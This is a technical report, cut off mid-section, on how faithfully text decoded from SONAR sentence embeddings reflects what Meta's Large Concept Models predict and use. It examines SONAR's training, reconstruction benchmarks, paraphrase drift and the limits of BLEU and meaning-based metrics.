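# How reliably decoded sentence embeddings report the reasoning of Large Concept Models

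## Large Concept Models and what it means to read one

A Large Concept Model (LCM) is a language model that writes one sentence at a time, whereas ordinary language models write one word or word piece at a time. Researchers at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group, published it in December 2024. The model represents each sentence as a *sentence embedding*, a fixed-length list of numbers. It outputs a new embedding, which a separate program turns into words, so people read a translation of what the model produced. How good the translation is, and whether it reflects the model's reasoning at all, are open questions.

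### One document through the model

Suppose a document reads: "The river rose overnight. Two villages lost power. Engineers reached the substation by noon." A segmentation program first splits this invented text into sentences. It also breaks up very long sentences, which encode badly. SONAR, a multilingual encoder and decoder that Meta had built earlier, then maps each sentence to a vector of 1,024 numbers. In the design that *SONAR* (2023) sets out, the encoder pools everything it has computed about a sentence into that single vector, and the decoder later works from the vector alone. Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, call each of these vectors a *concept*. In their experiments, a concept is one sentence, represented by its SONAR embedding.

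The LCM receives the three vectors in order and computes a fourth, the *predicted vector*. Meta's better versions do this by diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it in steps. The SONAR decoder then converts the predicted vector into a sentence, the *decoded text*, such as "Power returned in the evening."

If the document continues, the LCM adds the predicted vector to its context and computes a fifth. It doesn't use the decoded text, so it could run to the end of a document with the decoder switched off. Barrault and colleagues contrast this design with an earlier system, SentenceVAE, which has to decode each predicted sentence and encode the text again before it can continue. The LCM's stopping rule also uses vectors. The developers put the sentence "End of text." at the end of every training document, and generation stops once the predicted vector has a cosine similarity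 above 0.9 with the embedding of that sentence.

In the basic design, Meta trained the encoder and decoder beforehand, largely on translation, and kept them frozen while it trained the LCM. This lets the decoder turn one sequence of predicted vectors into text in any of 200 languages without a second run of the LCM, and an LCM that Meta trained only on English could summarize Vietnamese and Burmese articles.

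Unlike an LCM, a token-based model has a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces, called tokens, usually around 100,000 of them. The model gives each token a probability, the sampling procedure picks one, and that token becomes part of the next input. The text on the screen is therefore the same text the model uses as input for the next step, though it doesn't necessarily explain the model. An LCM has no vocabulary of sentences to choose from because the number of possible next sentences is practically unlimited. It outputs a point in a continuous space, where real sentences are scattered points, and a decoder turns that output into text.

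### Scale and tasks

Barrault and colleagues first compared several designs with about 1.6 billion parameters, trained on about 1.3 trillion tokens. They scored these models on predicting the next sentence of stories, web pages, Wikipedia articles and books, then fine-tuned them to write short stories on request. The two diffusion versions scored 33.4 and 33.6 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text, close to the 34.9 scored by a small token-based model they trained on the same data.

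They then scaled one diffusion design to 7 billion parameters and trained it on 2.3 billion documents, containing 142.4 billion sentences or about 2.7 trillion tokens. The abstract on Meta's publication page for *Large Concept Models* gives 7.7 trillion tokens. This report uses 2.7 trillion because the revised version that Barrault and colleagues submitted on 15 December 2024 gives that figure in both the abstract and the description of the training run.

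The 7B model's main tasks were summarization and summary expansion, in which the model writes a longer document from a summary. When summarizing CNN and Daily Mail articles, it scored 36.5 on ROUGE-L, slightly above instruction-tuned Mistral-7B (36.1) and Llama-3.1-8B (35.0). It led by more on XSum, a set of BBC articles with very short summaries. Neither task tests whether the model can carry an argument through several steps.

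The LCM was less fluent than the three token-based models of similar size. On a classifier that estimates whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles scored 0.77, while theirs scored 0.96 or more. Barrault and colleagues suspect that such classifiers are biased towards text written by language models, since the human reference summaries also scored lower, at 0.85. That explanation fits CNN and Daily Mail but not XSum, where the human summaries scored 0.99, above every model, and the LCM scored 0.68. On summary expansion from the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the LCM's score fell to 0.47.

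The LCM may have predicted a poor vector, or the decoder may have turned a good vector into an awkward sentence, and a reader cannot tell which from the text alone. Barrault and colleagues attribute some of the difference in wording on the expansion task to the decoder, which learned from translation and tends to paraphrase.

### Why it looks easy to read

Interpretability researchers who study token-based models usually have to build tools to find meaning in internal states that have no obvious meaning. An LCM seems to remove this problem, because every vector it outputs is in a space that already has a decoder, so each step can be decoded into a sentence. The paper encourages this view. Its opening figure presents summarization as "reasoning in an embedding space of concepts", with five sentence vectors going in and two coming out, and the introduction says that the aim is to model the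 underlying reasoning process separately from any particular language. Meta's release announcement (2024) described the core idea as decoupling reasoning from language representation. If the reasoning happens in sentence vectors, and each vector can be translated into a sentence, then one can read the reasoning by decoding the vectors in order.

Barrault and colleagues claim less than that, though. They expect the explicit sentence-level structure to make long output easier for a human to read and local edits easier for a user to make. Both expectations are reasonable. For example, a user could presumably replace one sentence vector and let the model continue from there. But the paper reports no experiment on either benefit, and both concern the document, which can be easy to read and edit without revealing how the model produced it.

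The same paper's conclusion warns that small modelling errors could produce vectors "which do not correspond to valid sentences", so that the decoder outputs no correct sentence. A reader would notice this failure because the text would be garbled. When explaining how they measure prediction quality, Barrault and colleagues also say that the decoder might shift a vector unlike any real sentence's embedding to the nearest plausible one. This would be harder to notice, because the reader would see a well-formed sentence that the LCM had not quite predicted.

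### Faithful and plausible readouts

Decoded text is a *readout* when someone uses it as evidence of what the model represents. The standard terms for judging such evidence come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). *Plausibility* is how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and *faithfulness* is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". A faithful readout of an LCM therefore reports what the model actually represents and uses, while a merely plausible one reports something the model could well have represented.

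In one of their examples, which is close to the LCM's case, a classifier makes a decision and a second network, trained on explanations that people wrote, generates a sentence to justify it. The sentence will sound right because the network was trained to imitate human explanations, but it may have no connection to the decision. The SONAR decoder is similar in that Meta trained it separately from the LCM to produce sentences that people would write. Its advantage is that its only input is the vector the LCM output, so the decoded text at least depends on what the LCM produced.

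Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same verification as any other. This applies to the LCM even if its readability is part of the architecture rather than the product of an explainer added afterwards. They cite attention, the mechanism by which a network weights parts of its input, as a cautionary case. Researchers treated attention weights as a built-in explanation of the network's decisions until later work cast doubt on that interpretation.

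They also rule out having people judge faithfulness by inspection, the most natural check, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the interpretation. Human ratings and comparisons with human-written answers therefore measure plausibility. The LCM's ROUGE-L and fluency scores are evidence about the quality of its output but not about whether the readout is faithful.

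An explanation can also be useful without describing the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, even though the highlights would be meaningless as an account of how the model reasoned. Similarly, a garbled sentence decoded from an LCM may indicate that something went wrong with the predicted vector without showing what the vector represented.

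Faithfulness can be judged by degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful interpretation will probably never be found, because an interpretation approximates the model and so loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks and on which inputs. This approach suits the LCM, because its readout might be good enough for short news sentences and bad for sentences full of figures. Failure on sentences full of figures would not be a good reason to reject the readout for short news sentences.

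### Three questions to keep apart

Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that they leave open what a model's "reasoning process" is. For an LCM, the phrase could mean at least two things. It could mean the sequence of sentence vectors, which is how Barrault and colleagues use it, or the computation inside the network that produces each vector. The question of whether the text can be trusted therefore has to be split into three, and the answer to any one of them can be no even if the answers to the other two are yes.

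1. Does the decoded text match the vector? It fails if the predicted vector lies closest to the embedding of "Power returned on Tuesday" and the decoder writes "Power returned on Thursday."
2. Is the vector what later steps use? It fails if text and vector agree on "Engineers reached the substation", but swapping in the vector of an unrelated sentence leaves the next prediction as it was, because the network is drawing on the first sentence alone.
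3. Does either reflect the computation inside the network? It fails if the output runs "The crew repaired the line. Power returned.", as though the model had inferred one from the other, when in fact it predicted restored power because flood reports usually end that way.

Tests of decoding quality measure only whether the text matches the vector. Even with a perfect decoder, later steps could rely on something in the vector that the sentence doesn't express. The vector has room for it, since Meta stores each embedding as 1,024 16-bit numbers, or 2,048 bytes, while the average training sentence has 88 characters. Spare capacity doesn't prove that the LCM puts anything there, but it means we can't assume that a matching sentence expresses everything in the vector.

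The SONAR decoder works only on the vectors that enter and leave the LCM, not on the network's internal states. In the 7B model, a first layer maps each SONAR vector from 1,024 numbers to the LCM's internal width of 4,096. Five transformer layers then process the context and 14 more produce the new vector, which a last layer maps back to 1,024 numbers. Like other transformers, an LCM comes with no ready-made way to translate its intermediate states into text.

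### Who can test the readout

These questions would be easier to settle if outsiders could inspect Meta's trained model, but as far as the public record shows, they can't. Barrault and colleagues list code for training, evaluation and data preparation among their released material, but no trained LCM weights. Meta's announcement links to the paper and code for the LCM, whereas for Meta Motivo, a control model for virtual bodies, it offers "the code and model". A user asked for pretrained checkpoints soon after the release. That request is listed as closed in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / facebookresearch/large_concept_model issues and pull requests*, an index of the project's discussions from early 2025. The project's instructions, as copied in June 2026 in Gitpedia's *Large concept model*, still describe how to train a 1.6B model from scratch and offer no trained one.

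That leaves outsiders with two options. The first is to study SONAR, whose encoders and decoders Meta did release. *FLiP* (2026), for example, tested a linear method for extracting keywords from SONAR embeddings and found that it worked best in English. Such studies can show what a sentence's embedding contains and how the decoder turns it into text, but not what an LCM predicts or how it uses its own predictions.

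That requires training an LCM. Meta's recipe for the small version uses 32 GPUs, and the original small models were trained on a public dataset, so a well-equipped university group could train one. The 7B run took 256 GPUs. Findings on a 1.6B model trained by such a group would tell us about the design, but they would apply to Meta's 7B model only by analogy. At least one group has trained its own related model on top of the frozen SONAR encoder and decoder, though with a different training objective (*SONAR-LLM*, 2025).

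Meta has left part of the 2024 release unfinished. The Gitpedia copy from June 2026, a year and a half after publication, still lists one model variant as "coming soon". Work on the embeddings has continued, and *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot et al., 2026) presents a successor to SONAR that covers more than 4,200 language varieties. It also introduces Spectrum, a language model that takes the new sentence embeddings as input. Spectrum builds on the LCM but predicts tokens, so its output needs no sentence decoder.

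## How SONAR encodes a sentence as a vector and decodes it

SONAR's developers gave much less weight in training to reproducing a sentence word for word than to translating it. This weighting explains much of what SONAR preserves when it encodes and decodes a sentence.

### From a sentence to one vector and back

The developers started from NLLB 1B, a Meta translation model with about a billion parameters that covers 200 languages. It has an encoder and a decoder, each with 24 transformer layers. The encoder turns each token of a sentence into a vector that also reflects the words around it. NLLB's decoder can use all of these vectors at every step of the translation, including those for specific names and numbers.

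SONAR's decoder has no such access. The system averages the encoder's vectors into a single one, a step known as *mean-pooling*. For a sentence of $T$ tokens with encoder outputs $h_1, \dots, h_T$, the embedding is

$$e = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

Averaging ignores the order of the encoder's vectors, so the result keeps information about word order only because those vectors already reflect it. *SONAR* reports that taking the largest value in each dimension instead worked worse, and that using the output for a single end-of-sentence token made training unstable.

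The decoder then writes one token at a time. At each step it receives the embedding and the tokens it has written so far, and it gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole sentence $y$ is the product of these steps:

$$p(y \mid e) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, e)$$

The decoder can use $y_{<t}$, the text before token $t$, to predict token $t$ even where the embedding is vague.

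Encoding a sentence as a single vector reduces translation quality only slightly. A version of SONAR trained on translation alone scored 33.2 BLEU into English and 21.1 out of English, while NLLB 1B, whose decoder has full access to the encoder's outputs, scored 35.2 and 24.9. On COMET, a learned metric that tracks human judgement better than BLEU, the final version of SONAR came within about a point of NLLB in both directions.

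### What the training rewards

The finished system learned from three losses at once, with very different weights:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + 0.1\, L_{\text{distance}} + 0.01\, L_{\text{denoising}}$$

The translation loss penalizes the decoder when it fails to translate a sentence from that sentence's embedding. If a French sentence and a Swahili one have the same English translation, giving them similar embeddings makes the decoder's task easier, but the loss doesn't require it. A deep decoder can learn to produce the same sentence from quite different embeddings, and an earlier system, LASER, used a shallow decoder to discourage this. SONAR's decoder is deep, so two vectors that decode to the same text aren't necessarily close together.

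The distance loss deals with this directly by penalizing the squared distance between the embeddings of a sentence and its translation. On its own, it could be minimized by giving every sentence the same embedding. The other two losses prevent that, because the decoder couldn't tell sentences apart if they all had the same embedding.

For the denoising loss, the encoder receives a damaged copy of a sentence and the decoder must restore the original. This trains the encoder to keep detail in the embedding, while making the task harder than copying.

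After this training the developers froze the encoder and trained the decoder for another 50,000 steps, using a method they call *random interpolation decoding*. They took a sentence $s$ and its translation $t$, embedded both, and picked a random point on the line between the two embeddings:

$$z = \lambda\, e(s) + (1-\lambda)\, e(t), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

The decoder had to generate $t$ from $z$. This is ordinary translation at one end of the line and *auto-encoding*, or reconstructing a sentence from its own embedding, at the other. The procedure left the embeddings unchanged and altered only the text the decoder generates from them.

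### Exact wording against shared meaning

The developers compared several combinations of losses on FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in 200 languages. One of their tests, auto-encoding BLEU, measures how closely a sentence matches the original after being encoded and decoded. Another, xsim++, tests the embeddings without the decoder. For each sentence in another language, it finds the English sentence with the most similar embedding and counts an error if that sentence isn't the translation.

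xsim++ is difficult because the English candidates include altered copies of the right answer, with a changed number, name or causal relation. For a French sentence that means "Two villages lost power", the search has to rank the English translation above "Three villages lost power."

| Training | Auto-encoding BLEU | xsim++ errors | BLEU into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 19.6% | 33.2 |
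| Translation and plain auto-encoding | 94.6 | 65.7% | 17.6 |
| Translation and denoising (weight 0.1) | 41.6 | 26.2% | 31.6 |
| Translation and distance (weight 0.1) | 27.2 | 14.3% | 31.7 |
| SONAR's mix of all three | 32.4 | 15.2% | 32.9 |
| SONAR's mix, decoder fine-tuned | 41.7 | 15.2% | 32.7 |

These are averages over 200 languages. With plain auto-encoding, the system reproduced sentences almost perfectly, so a single vector can hold nearly all the wording of a FLORES sentence. But search failed two times out of three, and the score for translation into English fell by almost half. The vectors still contained the numbers and names, since the decoder could restore them. Search and translation got worse because the system had learned separate representations for separate languages, so a sentence and its translation no longer lay close together.

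The developers chose the mix that kept translations of the same sentence close together. They deliberately gave up exact recall of the wording for meaning shared across languages, and a lack of space in the vector did not force that choice. An LCM depends on this shared meaning whenever it works in a language it never saw in training, but the loss of exact wording makes it harder for a reader to tell exactly what the model predicted.

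Auto-encoding BLEU is a poor measure of how much information a vector has lost, so the loss to the reader is hard to estimate. Fine-tuning the decoder raised the score from 32.4 to 41.7 without changing the embeddings, so at least nine points of the apparent loss came from the decoder. NLLB 1B, whose decoder receives the encoder's full output, scored only 39.0 on the same test, because its developers had trained it to translate, not to copy. BLEU also counts harmless synonyms, such as "warned" for "cautioned", as errors.

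The search errors are more worrying for a readout. Without the altered sentences, SONAR's error rate is 1.4%, so most of the 15.2% must come from sentences with a changed number, name or causal relation. In those cases, the altered sentence lies closer to the original than the correct translation does. An LCM that slightly misses its target could end up near a sentence with the wrong number. The test compares sentences across languages, though, and the risk within English may be smaller.

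### How well English survives

English does much better than the 200-language average, which includes many languages with little training data. Using SONAR's standard decoder, Barrault and colleagues measured auto-encoding BLEU scores for English of 79.5 on FLORES, 75.9 on news from CNN and the Daily Mail, 75.7 on web pages from the C4 corpus and 70.5 on books from Project Gutenberg. Their FLORES score comes from the development set and the 200-language average from the test set, so they aren't strictly comparable, but that can hardly explain a gap of almost 40 points. A more likely reason is that every translation pair in SONAR's training included English.

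BLEU combines the matches for runs of one, two, three and four words, so one changed word spoils several runs, and a score of 79.5 doesn't mean that 79.5% of the words are right. In a 20-word sentence, replacing one word in the middle lowers the score to about 86, and replacing two words that are well apart lowers it to about 71. The English scores therefore correspond to roughly one or two changed words in a sentence of that length. In practice the errors will be less evenly spread, and some sentences will be decoded intact while others lose a whole clause.

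Part of this loss, too, comes from the decoder. When Barrault and colleagues retrained the English decoder on embeddings with added noise, it scored between 85.6 and 88.0 on the same four collections.

SONAR's decoder can also decode vectors that its own text encoder didn't produce. Meta trained speech encoders to turn a recording into the embedding of its transcript, then decoded the results with the text decoder, which had not been trained on speech embeddings. The fine-tuned decoder scored 69.7 BLEU on English speech and 64.1 on French. This suggests the decoder may also work on the LCM's vectors, which come from a separate network too. But a speech encoder has one correct target for each recording, while an LCM has to predict one of many possible next sentences.

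### Long sentences

While preparing the LCM's training data, Barrault and colleagues split 10,000 documents, containing about 500,000 sentences, with two different segmentation programs. They then encoded and decoded every sentence and compared the quality scores by sentence length. With the programs' default settings, quality fell most clearly for sentences of more than 250 characters.

Sentences in the LCM's training data can be at most 200 characters long. The program that splits the text estimates how likely a sentence boundary is at each point, so it can cut an overlong sentence at the next most likely place. A concept in the training data is therefore sometimes only part of a sentence, and a badly placed cut can leave a short piece that still decodes badly once noise disturbs its embedding.

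Length is probably only part of the explanation. Without the cap, both programs did worse at every sentence length. In a separate analysis, plotted for texts of up to about 250 characters, Barrault and colleagues found that auto-encoding BLEU dropped by only 1–2% for the longer texts. Serious losses seem to begin above that range. SONAR's developers trained it on translation pairs, which are mostly rather short sentences, so a long sentence both contains more to store and is less like the training data. The LCM experiments don't separate these two causes.

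Li (2026) gives more exact figures in *ReconSpan*, which compares a different autoencoder with SONAR. Li took one passage from each of 500 Wikipedia articles that the new system had not trained on, at six lengths from 8 to 256 tokens. Both systems compressed each passage into a vector of 1,024 numbers and decoded it back into text.

| Length in tokens | SONAR: BLEU | SONAR: exact copies | ReconSpan: BLEU | ReconSpan: exact copies |
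|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70.3 | 14.6% | 87.9 | 70.0% |
| 16 | 72.2 | 6.6% | 84.4 | 45.2% |
| 32 | 66.8 | 0.8% | 56.3 | 2.2% |
| 64 | 45.4 | 0% | 28.1 | 0% |
| 128 | 16.7 | 0% | 16.0 | 0% |
| 256 | 6.0 | 0% | 8.7 | 0% |

SONAR reconstructs text well up to 32 tokens, but then declines steeply, and by 128 tokens most of the wording is lost. An English token averages roughly four characters, so 64 tokens are around 250 characters, close to the length at which Barrault and colleagues began to see problems.

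The comparison is somewhat unfair to SONAR. Li cut the text by counting tokens, so a short stretch usually begins or ends mid-sentence and a long one contains several sentences. SONAR's developers trained it on neither. Its decoder may well change a fragment to read like a full sentence, which would help explain why it reproduced only about one in seven of the shortest stretches exactly. The LCM's 200-character cap is meant to prevent inputs as long as the 128- and 256-token stretches.

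Even so, Li's results show the same trade-off that appeared in SONAR's development. ReconSpan was trained only to reconstruct text, and it copies short passages far more accurately than SONAR. When Li tested how well the vectors capture similarity of meaning, SONAR led on all four tasks, often by a wide margin. Li attributes this to SONAR's training with a similarity objective.

Li also trained other models to read ReconSpan's vectors without its decoder. They reliably identified the topic of a text but had difficulty with exact details. An LCM also takes in vectors that were designed for a decoder, but it is an open question whether it has the same difficulty with SONAR's vectors.

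### Words the decoder supplies

Lost detail is visible in a round trip because one can compare the result with the original. Detail that the decoder adds or restores by itself is harder to detect. When describing their tests, SONAR's developers warn that information in the output "may also be restored from the internal language modeling capabilities of the decoder", so it need not come from the embedding.

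One of their examples is a FLORES sentence about Dr. Ehud Ur, a professor at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Nova Scotia. SONAR returns all of these names correctly. But once the decoder has written "Halifax, Nova", it can add "Scotia" almost without using the embedding, because that word nearly always follows. Getting "Scotia" right is therefore almost no evidence about the vector. A decoder could not guess "Ehud Ur", however much ordinary text it was trained on, so that name must have come from the embedding.

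One could measure this difference for each word by comparing how probable the word is with and without the embedding:

$$\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, e) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The result would be near zero for "Scotia" and large for "Ur". *SONAR* reports no such comparison. Its auto-encoding and translation scores apply to whole sentences and count the decoder's lucky guesses as correct. Auto-encoding BLEU can therefore make the vector look better than it is, and it can also make the vector look worse when the decoder picks a synonym.

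The search tests avoid the problem because they don't use a decoder. When the right sentence ranks above its altered copies in xsim++, the embeddings must distinguish two villages from three. SONAR passes that test in most cases, which is the best evidence that its vectors contain such details and that its decoder isn't simply making them up.

When an LCM predicts a vector, there is no original sentence to compare the decoded one with. Suppose the vector represents engineers arriving somewhere by noon but is vague about the place. The decoder still has to produce a noun, and it will produce one that suits a sentence about engineers, perhaps "substation" or "site", so the reader sees a specific claim that was not in the LCM's prediction.

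Such guesses will tend to be right when the model predicts something ordinary and wrong when it predicts something unusual, which makes unexpected reasoning harder to detect. The decoder has to guess more often when the vector specifies details less clearly, and scores for whole sentences don't measure how clearly each detail is specified.

### Omnilingual SONAR

Meta presented a successor, Omnilingual SONAR, in March 2026. Janeiro and colleagues replaced the NLLB encoder and decoder with ones built from Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. The new encoder takes the sentence embedding from a special token at the start of the sentence instead of averaging over all tokens. The embedding still has 1,024 entries.

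In training the new space, Janeiro and colleagues' main change was to replace the distance loss with a *contrastive loss*, which pulls a sentence towards its translation and pushes it away from other sentences. A larger language model wrote some of these other sentences as near copies of the original. The near copies of "It was carrying a special mission unit", for example, included a negated version and one with 12 units. This trains the encoder on the kind of distinction that xsim++ tests.

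The xsim++ error rate across the FLORES languages fell from 15.3% for the original SONAR to 6.1%. On the 80 languages that every system in the comparison supports, it fell from 9.9% to 3.0%. The vector size didn't change, so many of the original's confusions between similar sentences must have come from its training and architecture rather than its vector size.

In shorter trial runs, Janeiro and colleagues also tested whether training with a decoder improves the encoder. The xsim++ error was 16.2% with the contrastive loss alone, and fell to 9.0% when a decoder also had to produce the translation from the embedding. The original trade-off therefore doesn't apply to all decoding. Plain copying had damaged the shared space, but translation improves it because the encoder has to keep the details that the translation needs.

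The decoded text also improved. Translation into English on FLORES rose from 52.9 to 55.4 on chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words. That is close to the 55.8 of a 3-billion-parameter NLLB model that uses the whole input. The SONAR developers' caution applies here too, because the new decoder has 1.8 billion parameters and started out as a language model, so it should be better at guessing. Janeiro and colleagues acknowledge that decoded quality depends on the decoder's training and capacity as well as on the embeddings. The drop in search errors is an improvement in the vectors, but the gain in translation could come from the vectors or the decoder. A translation score also doesn't measure how closely an English sentence matches the original after being encoded and decoded, which a reader of an English LCM would want to know.

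Another of their experiments shows the opposite risk, that a vector contains information the decoder can't recover. When they extended the encoder to more languages, they normally included a loss that kept its embeddings near their old positions. Without that loss for the original languages, the search error rate on FLORES was about the same (5.5% against 5.6%), but the existing decoder's translation score fell from 56.0 to 31.0. The embeddings still distinguished similar sentences but had moved away from the positions the decoder was trained on. A garbled sentence is therefore only weak evidence that its vector lacks information.

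## How wording and meaning change when a sentence is encoded and decoded

*SONAR* shows a sentence about Dr. Ehud Ur alongside its decoded version. In the decoded version, "chair" becomes "chairman", "cautioned" becomes "warned" and "early days" becomes "early stages". The other 33 of the original's 36 words, including every name, are unchanged.

"Early stages" means the same as "early days" here. "Warned" is a little stronger than "cautioned", but hardly anyone would draw a different conclusion from it. "Chairman" changes the meaning more, because many readers will take it to mean that Ur is a man, which "chair" doesn't imply. The decoder has added that claim, even if it is true.

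*Paraphrase drift* is a change in wording, and sometimes in meaning, that occurs when a sentence is encoded and decoded. SONAR's training probably explains much of it. One translator may translate a French verb as "warned" and another as "cautioned", and the training moves the embeddings of both English sentences towards that of the French one. The two English embeddings then lie close together and contain little information about which word was used, so the decoder can output the more common one. "Warned" and "early stages" look like the more common choices, but one example can't establish a pattern.

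The sentence compressor in *Tiny Transformers Excel at Sentence Compression* (2024) behaves similarly. It restores about 97% of tokens, but when a sentence contains too many rare expressions, it sometimes gets one wrong and tends to substitute a statistically likelier token. Many of its errors are easy to spot, such as "for all parenthesesns" for "for all namibians". SONAR's decoder, however, started out as a translation model and usually writes well-formed sentences, so a reader without the original may not notice the change.

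### From rewording to false claims

An encoder might be given this invented sentence: "Officials said on Tuesday that heavy flooding had forced about 300 families from their homes in two low-lying river villages." If the decoder writes "driven" for "forced", the rewording is harmless. If it drops "about", the sentence loses a nuance, because an estimate becomes an exact count. Changes of tense or scope, such as "some" becoming "most", can be just as small but matter more. If the decoder writes "800 families" or "had not forced", the sentence makes a different claim.

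The evidence for harmless rewording is good. SONAR's developers say that their system often paraphrases when it transcribes speech. SONAR also doesn't simplify difficult prose. In *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings*, Shardlow (2025) encoded and decoded 2,000 difficult sentences and their simpler versions from each of two English collections. The average reading level, measured in US school grades by the Flesch-Kincaid formula, changed by at most 0.13 of a grade, while the difficult and simple versions were about two and a half grades apart.

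However, the Flesch-Kincaid formula uses only the number of words per sentence and syllables per word, so a sentence about 800 families has the same reading level as one about 300. The embedding seems to record length well. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) found one entry in SONAR's embedding that has a correlation of −0.956 with sentence length, although the paper gives the embedding 768 entries instead of 1,024, so the details may need checking.

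The clearest examples of lost nuance and false claims come from a second experiment by Shardlow, who trained a small network to shift the embedding of a difficult sentence towards that of a simpler one, then decoded the result. In a German sentence about a generator, "around" seven watts became "up to" seven watts. Another German sentence, about Google putting 17 museums online over a year ago, became one about Google putting more than a thousand museums online 17 years ago. A Spanish trial criterion described women unwilling to abstain from sex or use contraception until day 140 of the study, and the output described women willing to use contraception until 40 days of pregnancy.

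The network had altered every vector between encoding and decoding, and it had learned to do this from English sentences only. The examples therefore show what the errors look like, but not how often SONAR alone makes them. Shardlow did find that the output was usually better for short sentences with few names.

The evidence that numbers survive encoding and decoding without added noise is encouraging but imprecise. Barrault and colleagues remark that SONAR reconstructs text with links, references and numbers "surprisingly well", although such text is easily lost once noise disturbs the embedding. They don't count errors in numbers separately, and the reconstruction scores of Shardlow and of Zinkovich and colleagues are also averages over whole texts. None of them reports how often encoding and decoding changes a number, a name or a negation, which is what someone reading an LCM's decoded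 sentences most needs to know.

### Why BLEU cannot tell these changes apart

For a single sentence, BLEU is

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word runs in the decoded sentence that also occur in the original. $B$ is 1 unless the decoded sentence is shorter than the original, in which case it lowers the score.

Suppose the decoder changes 300 to 800 in the flood sentence and leaves everything else alone. Of the 20 single words, 19 still match. The wrong figure also spoils two of the 19 pairs, three of the 18 triples and four of the 17 runs of four words:

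$$100 \cdot \left(\frac{19}{20}\cdot\frac{17}{19}\cdot\frac{15}{18}\cdot\frac{13}{17}\right)^{1/4} \approx 86$$

The same calculation for the other changes gives almost the same result:

| Change to the flood sentence | Effect on meaning | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "forced" becomes "driven" | None | 86 |
| "about" disappears | An estimate becomes exact | 86 |
| "300" becomes "800" | Wrong number | 86 |
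| "had forced" becomes "had not forced" | Claim reversed | 87 |

The reversed claim scores highest because inserting a word breaks up fewer runs of words than replacing one. All four versions score above the English averages for SONAR's standard decoder, which are all below 80. Their scores are close to the averages for the decoder that Barrault and colleagues retrained on noisy embeddings.

BLEU can score a false sentence higher than a nearly faithful one. With punctuation ignored, SONAR's version of the sentence about Dr. Ur scores about 82, because its harmless changes fall in three separate places. A version with only one word changed, wrongly placing him at the *American* Diabetes Association, would score about 93.

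### Scores that compare meaning

Some metrics penalize synonyms less. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word in its context, then matches words with similar representations. BLEURT is a model trained on human ratings of fluency and preserved meaning.

*SONAR* uses BERTScore to argue that its low BLEU on speech is partly due to paraphrase. On Spanish recordings, its transcripts scored 58.9 BLEU against 85.3 for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. Their BERTScores were much closer, at 0.936 against 0.979, but most BERTScore results fall within a narrow range. SONAR's Swahili transcripts scored 0.831 with only 25.7 BLEU, so a gap of 0.04 isn't trivial. The transcripts do contain some paraphrase, but BERTScore makes it hard to tell how much of the BLEU gap it accounts for.

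Zinkovich and colleagues wanted to reword queries to image models, such as a request to find the youngest person in a picture, so they first tested how well SONAR reconstructs 790 such queries. They report four metrics for the same round trips. For comparison, they also tested DeCap, which decodes embeddings from the image and text model CLIP, and GVAE, another text autoencoder.

| Metric | SONAR | GVAE | DeCap |
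|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| BERTScore | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT | 0.70 | −0.92 | −0.75 |

ROUGE-L counts the words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. A score of 0.88 together with a BLEU of 0.72 suggests isolated word changes in otherwise intact sentences, similar to those in the Dr. Ur example. The meaning-based scores are also high, but mainly in comparison with two systems that barely reconstruct text.

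Scores from different papers can't be compared directly. Ordinary BERTScore rarely falls as low as 0.11, so Zinkovich and colleagues presumably used a rescaled version, and their 0.90 doesn't mean the same as a 0.90 in *SONAR*. BLEURT also exists in versions with different scales. In Shardlow's round trips, it averaged 0.92 on the ASSET collection and between 0.82 and 0.86 on WikiAuto. WikiAuto's simple sentences had a lower reading level than ASSET's difficult ones but still scored lower, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference.

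Meaning-based metrics can also miss a serious error. *Coherence and Diversity through Noise* (2023) describes a system that paraphrases maths problems. In one problem, the system mistook an entity named A for the article "a", and the reworded problem no longer led to the solution. It still scored high on every automatic metric, although annotators were instructed to rate such a problem 0 or 1 for solvability.

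Asking a large language model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing helps only somewhat. Zinkovich and colleagues labelled 310 pairs of original and reworded queries by hand and compared the labels with automatic verdicts. Their best method combined detailed instructions to the model Qwen3-32B with filters for similarity, capital letters and final punctuation. Human annotators had rejected about a third of the rewordings that this method accepted. That rate doesn't apply to ordinary encoding and decoding, because many of the rewordings came from attacks designed to mislead a model, and a changed capital letter was enough to make one invalid. But it is a reason not to treat an automatic verdict of "same meaning" as settled.

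Checking individual relations between words is more promising. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) breaks the output into grammatical links, such as the link between a verb and its subject, and checks whether the source supports each one. This method accepts synonyms and can locate a wrong pairing of subject and object, which a judgement on the whole sentence can miss when most of the words overlap. However, an output that leaves out something essential still passes if the source supports everything it does contain.

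Because the original sentence is available in a round trip, one could address that weakness by also checking whether the decoded sentence supports everything in the original. This might catch a missing "about". For figures and names, a simple program that lists them in both sentences and compares the lists would give a useful error rate.

### Does the decoder explain the LCM's weak summary expansions?

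When the 7B LCM expanded news summaries into articles, the results matched the real articles less well than those of most token-based models did. Barrault and colleagues attribute this to paraphrasing, because the LCM's vectors go to a decoder "trained on a translation task that tends to paraphrase the initial content."

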